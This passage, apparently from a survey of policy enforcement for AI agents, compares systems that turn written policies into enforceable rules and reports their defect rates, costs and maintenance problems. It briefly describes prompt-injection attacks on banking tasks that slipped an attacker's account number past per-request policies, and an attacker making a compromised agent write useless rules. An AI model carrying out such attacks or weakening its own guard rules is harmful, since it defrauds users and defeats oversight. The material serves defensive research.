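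The violation counts depend on how one reads the clause in both policies that requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the violation rates without rules fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop, and most of the shop's hidden improvement disappears. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies this ambiguity as a basic limit on translation, because nobody can fully check that a formal rule agrees with a sentence that has more than one meaning.

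Omissions are harder to notice than bad rules, because a missing rule never blocks anything. Of the 40 violations left in the shop, 21 fell under two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues number every requirement in the policy and check that each has a rule. To test the rules, they have a model describe each one in ordinary language without seeing the original sentence, and the system compares the description with that sentence. This would probably catch the reversed payment rule, but it might well miss the basic economy mistake, since that rule matches its own clause and the exception is in another.

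### The cost of writing and maintaining rules

For the airline, NOMOS's translation took 40 model calls, which cost nothing on the company's own computers and $1.02 with a hosted frontier model. These figures exclude the preparation, in which a person had to write 34 conditions for the customer-service policies and code to evaluate each one. NOMOS is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the published rules but cannot repeat the translation. For 43 tools, *LEANGUARD* needed 45 rules, which a model drafted and people corrected.

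Rules also need attention after deployment, because a new tool may offer a way around an old rule, and two rules that work separately may conflict. NOMOS checks rules one at a time, so it would accept a pair in which each rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a similar problem for policies that give each step a risk score. It combines the scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, where each π is one policy's score. Five policies that each give a modest score of 0.2 produce a combined score of 0.67, which may be enough to stop useful work.

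As a remedy, it recommends running a new policy in a mode that records what the policy would have blocked, and enforcing it only after checking those records. It also recommends keeping every version of the policy so that a reviewer can later reconstruct why the monitor allowed or blocked a call. Organisations can reduce the programming by filling in templates, such as one that limits the number of steps, but someone still has to choose the limit.

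Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that developers tend to switch off protection altogether when it interferes too much with an agent's work, so overly strict rules can leave the agent with no protection. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found that the enforcement research it covered assumed correct policies and never studied the effects of incorrect ones. The defect rates from NOMOS begin to fill that gap, but only for a few policies.

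### Why general-purpose agents are harder

None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had concrete rules that applied across tasks. Hong and colleagues argue that this is because such rules are hard to write. An airline knows what its assistant is for and which tools it has, so it can list what the assistant must not do. The designer of a general-purpose agent does not know whether the next user will want to book a holiday, repair a database or write to a landlord, and an action such as deleting files may be the purpose of one task but seriously harmful in another.

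*Sapien* proposes generating a policy from each request before the agent reads anything that an attacker could have written. Hong and colleagues object that this approach relies either on a model, which may get the policy wrong, or on users, who are unlikely to write precise rules for every request.

A request may also lack the information that the rule needs. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, which writes a policy for each request, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 involved two bill-payment requests that did not name the account to be paid, so the policy could not restrict the recipient and allowed the attacker's account number. Because the NOMOS rules came from a standing policy on whom the agent may pay, they blocked those attacks, but they also blocked the genuine payment when its account number appeared only in the bill. As of May 2026, *Reframing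 LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found rules generated at run time in research papers but in none of the production systems it surveyed.

Users of coding agents usually write their standing rules as ordinary sentences in an instruction file, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public files of this kind and estimated that only 4% to 16% of their security rules matched a control built into Claude Code. A permission setting can enforce "never run npm publish", which concerns one command, but no setting can enforce a ban on putting customer secrets in logs, because the software would have to recognise a secret. Hong and colleagues' figure of 74% is far higher partly because they counted any rule that a developer could program, whereas Yan counted only controls that need no extra code.

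Even a clear rule may leave out details a program needs to enforce it. To enforce "run the full test suite before committing", a monitor needs the command that runs that project's tests. Zheng and colleagues found that about 74% of the policies a system could observe required such knowledge of the project or task, as did 95% of those on order or data flow. Their system, ActPlane, has the agent fill in the details and write the rule, which the operating system enforces. The agent can add restrictions but cannot loosen those that the user or company set beforehand. The rules it writes guard against the agent's own mistakes, but an attacker who controls the agent can make it write useless ones, so only the restrictions set beforehand protect against attack.
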